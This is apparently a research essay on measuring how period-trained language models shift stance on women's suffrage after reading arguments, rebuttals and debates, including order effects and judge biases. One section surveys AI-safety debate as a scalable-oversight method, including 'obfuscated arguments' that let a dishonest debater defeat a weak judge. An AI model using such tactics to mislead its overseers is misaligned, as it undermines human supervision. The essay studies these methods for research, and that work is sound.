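| Texts in the context | The rebuttal answers the argument | The rebuttal adds weight to one side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rebuttal | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reform argument | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.32 |

In the left-hand pattern, the rebuttal has no effect on its own, as one would expect if the baseline already includes it. It lowers the score only when paired with a reform argument, which double counting cannot explain. In the right-hand pattern, the rebuttal lowers the score by the same amount in log-odds (0.54) with or without the reform argument. It acts as an additional argument for the opponents, so the pair's score of 0.32 probably understates how well the reform argument withstands a reply.

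Real results are likely to fall between the two. Researchers still need to test each text alone, because they cannot interpret the score for both texts without the separate scores. If they can use only one format, the choice should depend on their question. One-sided exposure measures how far a text moves the model from the opinion of its time, and two-sided exposure measures how much of that movement remains when the model also reads a rebuttal.

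### Bare rebuttals, rejoinders and texts that answer objections

The simplest pair is a reform argument and a bare rebuttal. It gives each side one text and takes the least space, so talkie's context window has room for about 700 words from each side. But the reformer never gets to reply. A reader in 1889 might have known that reformers had already exposed a bad argument in the rebuttal, but a small model may not make the connection.

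Adding a rejoinder solves this and cuts each excerpt to fewer than 500 words. It also gives one side two texts, and in the ready-made exchanges that side is usually the one opposing reform. Ward's side both opened and closed the exchange in the *Nineteenth Century*, as Fuller did against Wayland. For a sequence in which the reformers speak first and last, a researcher could use Mill, Stephen and Becker on marriage. Running both kinds of sequence would show how much of the result comes from the extra text.

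That extra text can affect the result even when it adds little. In the two-advocate trials, all four Qwen configurations sided more often with the advocate who made more separate points, and Qwen3-8B with thinking did so 59 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro sided more often with the advocate who made fewer. To test whether a rejoinder works by answering the rebuttal, the researcher can replace the rejoinder with a reform argument of the same length on another point. If the score is the same, the effect came from adding more reform argument, and answering the rebuttal contributed nothing.

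The remaining option is a reform text that deals with objections itself. Mill's passage on marriage does this briefly, and Gerrit Smith's letter to Smylie does it at length. O'Keefe's results suggest that such texts are slightly more persuasive than those that ignore the other side, provided they refute the objections they raise. McGuire's results suggest that they help mainly against those objections. A researcher could test this in a model by following Mill's passage with Stephen's argument about the captain, which Mill anticipated, and then, in a fresh context, following the same passage with an objection Mill did not anticipate.

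This format does not replace a real opponent. The reformer chooses which objections to raise and how well to state them, so the selection problem returns. The whole text also has one speaker, and a model that agrees with whoever spoke will agree with the reformer just as readily. In the experiment, this format counts as one-sided exposure to a stronger version of the reform argument.

Shortening a text can turn one of these forms into another. If a researcher keeps Smylie's claim in Smith's letter but cuts part of the answer, the excerpt becomes a message that mentions an objection without refuting it, which was the least persuasive type in O'Keefe's review. Cutting an argument's final sentence may also weaken it. In 17 studies that O'Keefe pooled, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than those that left it out, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Both excerpts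 in a pair should therefore keep their authors' conclusions.

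## Simulated debates and transcripts of real ones

Even a carefully cut pair of texts can leave the main point unanswered. Stephen's book hardly touches Mill's argument that women need the vote to protect themselves, and no choice of excerpt can supply the missing reply. The case for debate as an exposure format is that each speaker has to deal with what the other has just said, so weak points should come out. In a debate, Mill's side could repeat the argument and ask for an answer. Readers would notice if the opponent changed the subject, and Mill's side could attack a bad answer.

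### An idea from AI safety

Research on debate between AI systems began with the question of how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Their central claim was that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

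One of their examples shows why a weak judge might be enough. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number. The judge can't count them all, but can check whether any single number is prime. Alice must also state how many primes fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge checks. Since a false total always leads to a false claim about a single number, Alice does best to tell the truth from the start.

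Only parts of the suffrage debate can be narrowed like this. Bright claimed that men's votes protected women. A suffragist could narrow that claim to married women's property, then to their wages, and then to whether English law before 1870 gave a wife's wages to her husband, which anyone can look up. The dispute between Mill and Stephen over who should have the last word in a marriage doesn't reduce to any such fact.

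The theory also assumes that refuting one step of an argument decides the debate. In the ideal version of the game, each debater follows a single line of argument and loses by switching to another. But the case for women's votes rests on several separate arguments, so a suffragist who lost the argument about taxation could still be right about self-protection. Irving and colleagues recognised a similar problem with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. They also admitted that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden picture and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because the judge might hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment.

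### What judges gain from a debate

The first strong results with language models came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. They could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help. Human judges did so 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent. A single advocate, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, helped much less. Model judges were then right 54 percent of the time and human judges 78 percent.

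Much of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave the judge information it lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate beat a single advocate on all nine tasks. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question directly, and the number of turns hardly mattered. A 1913 model that has learned the standard arguments on both sides of the suffrage question is closer to a judge from which nothing is hidden.

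The claim that exchange exposes weak points did poorly in a more direct test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems and a critic agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If the same holds for moral arguments, a well-matched pair of texts already provides most of what a debate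 can offer. It may not hold, since a judge can test an objection to a program by running through an example, and few objections to women's suffrage can be tested that way.

A debater can also sometimes hide a weak point in a long argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which the debater on the wrong side makes an argument so long and complicated that the opponent has no short reply. Stringfellow's survey of the Bible presents a similar difficulty, because he could cite a verse in ten words and Weld often needed a page to answer it properly.

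Newer work suggests that small models may be poor judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about little-known scientific topics before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The table shows results for models that the researchers did not give a particular belief.

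| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma ended up doing no better than chance at choosing between two answers. Gemma is about the same size as Ranke-4B.

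Debate could also entrench an existing belief. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate, but rose from 11 to 21 percent after a session with a single advocate. Hearing both sides seems to have given it more support for what it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from about 4 to 20 percent after a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debates about COVID-19 improved accuracy by 15.2 percent among human judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 percent among sceptics. A period-trained model that leans against women's suffrage could therefore lean further against it after a balanced debate, even if the suffragist argued better.

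All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count how often debate led the judge to the right one. An exposure experiment has no such check. A researcher could treat the modern verdict on suffrage as correct, but the score would measure how close the model had come to modern opinion, not whether the debate had brought out the better arguments.

### Arguing for a side the debater rejects

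Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions without known answers. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four won more often when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand.

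The effect is easiest to see with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Suppose two equally skilled debaters each gain 50 points when they argue for what they believe and lose 50 when they argue against it. The gap between the sides is then 100 points, and the formula gives the favoured side this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

A period-trained model is at a disadvantage when it must argue for reform, because it is arguing against its own leaning. In an invented example, the model's baseline support for suffrage is 0.30, and the opponents of suffrage could win 64 percent of the debates even if the two cases were equally good. Having two copies of the model swap sides doesn't help, because both copies lean the same way. A modern model writing both parts would probably have the opposite bias, since it leans towards suffrage.

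Quality ratings of the speeches may not reveal the bias. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments from the same debater, it rated those against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A researcher who used such ratings to check that both sides were argued equally well could conclude that the reform side had the advantage even though it was less persuasive.

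The judge's beliefs may also explain the advantage. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with agreement of about 85 percent across repeated debates. The researchers attribute this largely to the judge's beliefs, although one side may also have had better arguments. If the debaters shared those beliefs, as modern chat models often do, then a debater arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's, and its advantage might have little to do with how well it argued. The same problem would arise with a period-trained debater and a period-trained judge.

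It is also unclear whether a base model has beliefs that would hold it back in this way. It can continue a suffragist's speech without having been trained to give honest opinions of its own. A shortage of suffragist writing in its training text might hold it back instead. A researcher could check this by comparing the probability the model gives to each next word in speeches from both sides that were kept out of training. If it predicts Ward's allies much better than Fawcett's, it will probably also write their side of the debate better.

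A debater may not stay on its assigned side. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes three-way political debates in which GPT-3.5 played a Republican, a Democrat and a default speaker with no assigned party. When the default speaker leaned toward one party, the other party's speaker tended to drift toward it too. A period-trained model playing a suffragist might similarly give ground to its opponent over the course of a debate, and a reader would take this for a concession forced by the argument.

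### Four ways to stage the debate

A researcher can have a period-trained model argue both sides, set two period-trained models against each other, ask a modern model to write both sides, or give the period-trained model the transcript of a real debate. Each option puts different text into the model's context.

| Who supplies the words | What enters that did not exist at the time | What is missing |
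|---|---|---|
| One period-trained model | Invented facts, and modern habits if the model has had chat training | Coherence over several turns, and an opponent with different leanings |
| Two period-trained models | The same, plus later events if one has a later cutoff | Coherence, and equal ability on the two sides |
| A modern model | Modern knowledge, values and phrasing | A reliable grasp of what people then thought |
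| Real speakers | Only the researcher's cuts and headings | Any reply to a point that nobody raised |

**One period-trained model** keeps later ideas out better than the other simulated options, but it would be a poor debater. *Chronologic*, by Underwood and colleagues, scored models on writing short passages that might have appeared in a given period and setting. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and its base version 12.6, while the best commercial model scored 71.7. On filling in missing sentences and phrases, which should be easier than writing a rebuttal, the chat version scored 6.3 and GPT-6 Astra 93.0. The chat version did write better period passages than GPT-4o, so it struggles more with following complicated instructions than with prose. TypewriterLM is probably weaker still. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage, Luo and colleagues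 report 36.1 percent for TypewriterLM and 49.8 for talkie, where guessing would get 25.

Short turns would help. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, so a whole debate took about 600 words and would fit easily into talkie's context window. Talkie could still become incoherent, a problem that Yakura and colleagues avoided by keeping participants' conversations with it short, but a shorter debate makes this less likely.

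**Two period-trained models** can start from different positions, which removes some of the bias against the reform side. Talkie and TypewriterLM would be a poor pair, because talkie could bring up the later suffrage victories. Talkie is also the stronger model, so it would have to argue each side equally often to keep its ability from favouring one side.

A better pairing would be two copies of TypewriterLM, one trained further on suffragist writing and the other on anti-suffragist writing. Each would then lean toward the side it had to defend. The researcher would have to match the two sets of texts in size, date and genre. The further training could also make each copy repeat its sources instead of answering its opponent.

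A modern model can follow an argument and answer it, but it introduces anachronisms. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, placed most of the real continuations in the early 20th century and most of GPT-4o's in the 21st. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period closely but was less coherent.

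Further training on about 2,000 period passages brought GPT-4o-mini's style into line with the real texts, as measured by the dating model. But when human experts were shown four answers to the same question, three from models and one from a period book, they correctly identified the real one 56 percent of the time. They chose the specially trained model's answer 30 percent of the time and an answer from one of the two ordinary versions of GPT-4o the remaining 14 percent. Some of the ordinary models' answers included telltale remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known".

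Newer models are much better at imitating the prose of a particular date. In *Chronologic*, the dating model usually placed GPT-6's imitations within four years of the target date. But Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever makes the past look different from the present, such as by giving a novel's characters "thees" and "thous" that don't belong there or making its women too pious. In a suffrage debate, this would hurt the anti-suffrage side most. A modern imitation of Ward might lose her moderation and express little but piety and contempt for women.

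*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that model judges rated debate speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts. If a researcher used a modern model to fill a gap in a historical exchange, that side might therefore gain an advantage from its polished style alone. Researchers who use modern speeches at all should have a modern model write both sides and treat the results as a separate condition.

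A real transcript avoids most of these problems because its speakers used the words of their time and usually believed in the side they defended. The obvious sources are the 1845 debate between Blanchard and Rice and the Commons debates on women's suffrage. But real debaters can also talk past each other, as Blanchard and Rice sometimes did, and the Commons debates of the period include no women, because women could not sit in Parliament until 1918.

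Length is a bigger obstacle, because Blanchard and Rice spoke for four days and even TypewriterLM's context window holds only about 6,000 words. The best excerpt would follow one disputed claim through the speeches, keeping only the claim, the reply and the answer to the reply. That is roughly the single line of argument that Irving and colleagues had in mind. Taking a page from each speech would cover more subjects but lose the exchange, which was the reason for using a debate.

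A period-trained model may also have memorized the transcript. TypewriterLM's training text includes 193 million tokens of Hansard, which may well include Mill's speech of 1867. The researcher should test whether the model can continue each speech from its opening lines and, if it can, prefer debates from local newspapers.

### Following which argument answers which

A transcript is more useful than separate speeches only if the model can tell which argument answers which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* on 22 debates, 19 from an online encyclopedia of arguments and three made from the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed the dataset's record of which arguments attack or support which others, gave four models the arguments as a numbered list, and asked the models to rank them by strength.

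They compared the rankings with those from a formal method called QuAD, which gives every argument a starting score of 0.5 and then adjusts it for attacks and support. Suppose Mill's argument meets one unanswered rebuttal. QuAD multiplies Mill's score by one minus the rebuttal's score, so Mill's score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. If a rejoinder then attacks the rebuttal, the rebuttal falls to 0.25 and Mill's argument recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. A reader who follows the exchange should likewise support Mill less after the rebuttal, then regain part of that support after the rejoinder.

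Without help, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with QuAD's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step raised this to 0.46 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 on the play. With the same help, the models did worse on longer acts, with a correlation of 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments and 0.33 for the act with 39. Rankings also got worse when the researchers disrupted the order of the discussion.

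A model can notice the attacks and still correlate poorly with QuAD, because QuAD starts every argument at the same strength, while the model may reasonably mark an argument down for being silly in itself. Even so, the results are discouraging for period-trained models. Llama 3 70B, with more than five times talkie's parameters, reached a correlation of only 0.04 on the encyclopedia debates without help. Talkie's small window has little room for worked examples, and a base model that answers "yes" or "no" can't reason step by step first. Short exchanges with one claim at issue are the safest choice, and labels such as "Mr. Rice, in reply to Mr. Blanchard" may supply some of the links between arguments that the model can't work out itself.

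### Debater, judge or silent reader

The same debate can produce three different measurements, depending on whether the tested model argues for one side, decides who won, or reads the transcript and then answers the original question.

When a model takes part in a debate, its own arguments enter the context and affect its later answer, along with the opponent's. Suppose a model starts at 0.30, scores 0.50 after arguing for suffrage and 0.16 after arguing against it (invented numbers). The average of the two scores is 0.33, only 0.03 above the baseline, and in log-odds even that gain almost disappears. The assigned side moved the score 0.17 above or below that average, so nearly all of the shift comes from the role. A researcher who ran only the suffragist role would report a gain of 0.20. The models in Geng's debates were also debaters, so their high rates of change don't show what reading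 a debate would do.

As a **judge**, the model can be asked which speaker argued better or which answer is right. The first question is about the performance, so a model could name Rice while still favouring abolition. The second is about the proposition and is closer to the stance score, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that even modern models have had little training in judging debates. A base model would need a document that naturally ends in a verdict, such as a report of a debating society's vote, and its answer would then be a prediction of how an audience of the time voted. For a Commons debate, this prediction would be especially uninformative, because no bill to give women the parliamentary vote became law before 1918, and a model that had learned this could predict defeat whatever the speakers said.

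A verdict on the speakers also has no baseline, because there is no performance to judge before the debate. The researcher therefore can't measure a shift and can only compare verdicts between debates, for instance by replacing one speaker's strong reply with a weak one. This is a useful test of whether the model can tell a strong argument from a weak one, but a change in the verdict doesn't mean that the model's support for suffrage has changed.

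As a **silent reader**, the model writes nothing, and the researcher measures the shift the same way as for a single text or a pair, so all the formats can go on one scale. Every model can also read the same transcript, whereas a debate that the model helps to write usually differs between runs.

This role also relies on probabilities, the measure on which period-trained models do best. Even so, Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's base model preferred the real answer to the false ones on only 24.9 percent of the writing questions, against 8.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. They concluded that no model they tested is yet a firm basis for studying how a statement's probability changes with its historical context. Small shifts in a silent reader's score therefore need support from several transcripts and more than one model.

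## Whether order should matter and how much it does

A model reads the speeches in a debate one after another, so one side's words come last before the question. If the score depends on which side that is, the researcher is partly measuring how they arranged the texts. An order effect is a difference in the model's final stance caused only by changing the order of the texts. Primacy is an order effect that favours the first text, and recency is one that favours the last. Not every order effect is a mistake, so it helps to know first when an ideal reader would ignore order.

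### Why an ideal reader ends in the same place

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and two texts A and B, the likelihood of reading both is the same in either order:

A, then B: P(A | H) × P(B | A and H) = P(A and B | H)

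B, then A: P(B | H) × P(A | B and H) = P(A and B | H)

The same two lines hold if H is false, so the final odds cannot depend on the order. This is true even if the texts aren't independent. If one pamphlet repeats another, whichever is read second may add nothing, but the final odds are the same either way.

One exception seems to arise when the reader isn't sure of the evidence. Bayes' rule assumes that the reader becomes certain of what they have learned, and a letter reporting that New Zealand's elections had gone smoothly since women got the vote would not make anyone certain of it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The reader gives the uncertain claim E a new probability and adjusts everything else to fit:

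P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not E) × P_new(not E)

Order can matter here. In an invented example, a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the elections went smoothly. The letter raises this to 0.8, and a hostile editorial then lowers it to 0.3. If the same two values come in the opposite order, the reader ends at 0.8 and is therefore more favourable to women's suffrage.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that Jeffrey conditionalization's sensitivity to order is not a defect. As Cassell (2019) explains the argument in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, swapping the probabilities a reader reaches after each experience does not swap the experiences themselves. Suppose a letter raises a reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and an editorial then lowers it to 0.3. The letter multiplies the odds by 4,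 and the editorial divides them by about 9. That editorial is much more forceful than one that takes a reader from 0.5 to 0.3. If the same editorial comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to about 0.10, and the letter then raises it to 0.30, the same final value as before.

Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that an experience should be described by its effect on the odds rather than by the probability the reader reaches. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses a theorem by Carl Wagner that supports this idea. The theorem says that, under weak assumptions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order when each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether it comes first or second.

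Researchers should report how much a text changes the model's log-odds, because a result like "Wright brings the model to 0.15" also depends on everything the model read before Wright's text.

### When reversing the texts changes what they say

The more important exception for this experiment is texts that answer each other. If the researcher shows Creighton's rejoinder before the replies by Fawcett and Dilke, it answers arguments the reader has not seen. Fawcett then seems to have had the last word, although she wrote before Creighton.

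This doesn't contradict the proof above, which compares the same information in two orders. Here the order itself provides information about who had read whom and whose points went unanswered. A reader who has no other evidence of this would be right to let the order affect their view.

Headings with authors and dates largely remove the problem, because an ideal reader can use them to work out the original exchange, whatever order the texts are in. A small model may be unable to do this, since even the modern models in Sanayei's test ranked arguments less well when the discussion was out of order. When texts reply to each other, an order effect may therefore partly reflect the model's failure to reconstruct the exchange. Two texts written without reference to each other, such as Mill's chapter on marriage and Cooper's *Female Suffrage*, give a cleaner test of order effects.

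### The belief-adjustment model

People do not behave like the ideal reader. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out the best-known account of when they show primacy and when they show recency in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current belief and adjusts it for each new item:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(x_k) is the person's rating of that item, R is the reference point they rate it against, and w_k is the weight they give it. When people treat items as evidence for or against a claim, R is 0 and the ratings run from −1 to +1.

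The weight of an item depends on S_(k−1), the person's belief before receiving it. For an item against the claim, the weight is an adjustment rate multiplied by S_(k−1). For an item in favour, it is the rate multiplied by 1 − S_(k−1). The more strongly someone believes the claim, the more an item against it lowers the belief and the less an item in favour raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

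Suppose a reader starts at 0.30 on women's suffrage, with an adjustment rate of 0.4. The reform argument rates +1 and the rebuttal −1.

| Order | After the first text | After the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Reform, then rebuttal | 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58 | 0.58 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.35 |
| Rebuttal, then reform | 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.51 |

Each text changes the belief more when it comes second. The reform argument raises the belief by 0.28 when it comes first and by 0.33 after the rebuttal has lowered it. The rebuttal lowers the belief by 0.12 when it comes first and by 0.23 when it comes second. A Bayesian reader who responded the same way to each text alone, moving to 0.58 after the reform argument or to 0.18 after the rebuttal, would end at 0.41 in either order.

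The gap between the two orders is 0.16, the square of the adjustment rate, whatever the starting stance. If both texts were half as strong, the gap would be 0.04. Strong opposing texts should therefore show the largest order effects, and an experiment on people supports this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the items were further apart in subjective value. Training people to understand the task did not eliminate the effect.

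*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. On this account, a growing series of suffragist texts would end at the same score in any order, and order would matter only once an opponent's text was added.

The predicted order effect also depends on when people give their judgment. If they judge after every item, conflicting evidence in a short series should produce recency, as in the example. If they judge only at the end and the items are simple, they tend to start from the first item and make one adjustment for the rest, which produces primacy. But people cannot easily hold long or complicated items in mind until the end, so they adjust as they go even if nobody asks for a judgment, and this again produces recency. In a long series, the prediction is primacy in either case, as people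 become less responsive to new items. Ward's Appeal and Fawcett's reply are long, complicated and few in number, so Hogarth and Einhorn would expect recency from human readers whether they judged after each text or only at the end.

For a language model, the distinction between the two kinds of judgment can disappear. If the researcher deletes each question after reading the probabilities, the final context is the same as if nobody had asked earlier, so the final score is the same too. The scores can differ only if the question or the model's answer stays in the context.

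### What delay does to human readers

Early research on persuasion did not settle whether the first or the last argument has more influence. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many of the studies that followed from psychologist Carl Hovland's work after the Second World War found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell explained part of this disagreement in 1959 by varying the timing. They edited the transcript of a damages suit to put all the material for the plaintiff in one block and all the material for the defendant in another. Subjects received the two blocks either together or a week apart, and gave their opinions either right after the second block or a week later.

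| Gap between the two sides | Opinion straight afterwards | Opinion a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | No clear order effect | Primacy |
| One week | Recency | No clear order effect |

Miller and Campbell explained the pattern by forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. A week after the first block, people have forgotten much of it while the second is still fresh, so the second has more influence. When both blocks are a week old, that advantage is gone, and a smaller advantage for the first block can appear.

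Dennis Chong and James Druckman found something similar with political messages in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). Competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) quote their explanation that "the accessibility of previous arguments tends to decay over time". But people who had thought carefully about the earlier message tended to stick to the opinion they formed then. Druckman, Fein and Leeper also found that the first message could prevail when people chose what to read next.

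Neither of these mechanisms operates inside a context window, where there is no wait between texts and the model cannot choose what it reads. The closest human comparisons are Miller and Campbell's subjects who read both sides together and answered immediately, and Chong and Druckman's subjects who received competing messages at the same time. Neither group showed a clear order effect. If a period-trained model shows a strong recency effect, something other than this kind of forgetting must be causing it. One possible cause is that the model is continuing in the voice of whoever spoke last.

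### Reversing the two sides in front of a model

To measure how order affects a language model's verdict, Suttle and Lillis took the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1 and reran them with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 11 to 58 percent across their 20 judge configurations.

Not all of those changes came from the order, because models also vary when they answer the same question twice. Suttle and Lillis recorded how often each judge gave its usual answer to a case when it saw no arguments. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability p, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The last column below shows this figure, which is a maximum for repeated runs without arguments because the real rate is lower if some cases produce steadier answers than others.

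| Judge | Verdict changed on reversal | First party won | Usual answer without arguments | Expected disagreement from repetition, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 93% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 97% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31% | 58% | 86% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% | 21% |
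| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% | 40% |

Gemini's changes could be entirely due to ordinary variation between runs. So could Magistral's, although its lean toward the second party suggests that order had some influence. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of reversal is substantially greater than ordinary instability in almost all cases, but they measure instability by how often a single run departs from the usual answer, and two runs can disagree almost twice as often as that. Running the original order again would have given a better comparison. A stance score avoids this problem because it does not vary between runs.

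In the published figures, seven of the 20 configurations had a statistically significant lean, two toward the first party and five toward the second. The text counts eight, but the figures for Gemini show no significant lean. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict most often but had almost no lean. Averaging its verdicts would make order appear not to matter, even though more than half of them depended on the arrangement or on chance.

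Small models also seem sensitive to order even when the better argument is obvious to people. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two sizes of Gemma 4 compare the quality of 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. They call a change in the model's preference after the swap a "presentation flip". Where human raters had only a weak preference, the 31-billion-parameter model flipped on 16.6 percent of pairs and the smaller model, which they label 4B, on 35.1 percent. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the larger model flipped on only 2.6 percent, but the smaller one still flipped on 22.7 percent. The smaller Gemma is the better guide to TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B, so a researcher should expect order to matter even when a good argument is paired with a plainly bad reply.

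### Position against labels and wording

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) used a similarly small version of Gemma 4 to separate position from two things that people often confuse with it. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project. In some versions, one document was an official guideline and the other was a recent team update. Fitch ran four arrangements of each pair and recorded e, the model's log-odds preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile".

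| Score | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

"Waterfall" comes last in e₁ and e₄, and first in e₂ and e₃. It belongs to the update in e₁ and e₂, and to the guideline in the other two. That gives two separate measures:

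position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

source effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

A model's preference for the word "Waterfall" itself affects all four scores equally, so it cancels out of both. In a pilot without the full crossing, word preferences produced a false swing of 1.58, about six times the position effect in Fitch's cleanest condition.

In that condition, the source effect was 1.054 and the position effect was −0.265, where the minus sign indicates primacy. If a model were otherwise evenly split, a word would get a stance score of 0.74 for coming from the fresh update, or 0.57 for coming first. The source effect was about four times as large, but it combines the effects of the document's label and wording, which the test cannot separate.

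All ten of Fitch's templates showed primacy, but its size ranged from 0.172 to 0.884. For the same disagreement between documents, a model otherwise evenly split between the two words would give the first word a probability of 0.54 in the weakest template and 0.71 in the strongest. Primacy was strongest when the documents had neutral labels and identical wording except for the recommended word. A suffragist speech and its rebuttal differ in wording throughout, so their order effect might be toward the lower end of that range. But Fitch tested only 13 word pairs on one model, and choosing between project-management terms is very different from taking a position on the vote. Even so, the variation across templates is a reason not to apply a position effect measured in one template to another.

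The strength of the source effect complicates the use of the dated headings recommended above. In Fitch's test, the update beat the official guideline. A model might similarly favour a text headed 1912 over one headed 1869 because it seems more up to date, whatever their order in the context. A researcher who uses dates should also run the same texts without them.

### Primacy in one task, recency in another

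Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. In Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, the classic evidence for primacy in people, participants formed a better impression of someone when a list of the person's traits began with the good ones. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the experiment for three chatbots with 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one list began with the good traits and the other with the bad.

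| Model | Chose between the two: good first / bad first | Rated separately: good first higher / bad first higher / tied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 65.5% / 31% | 9.5% / 23% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% / 47.5% | 1.5% / 59% / 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Declined to choose | 5% / 17.5% / 77.5% |

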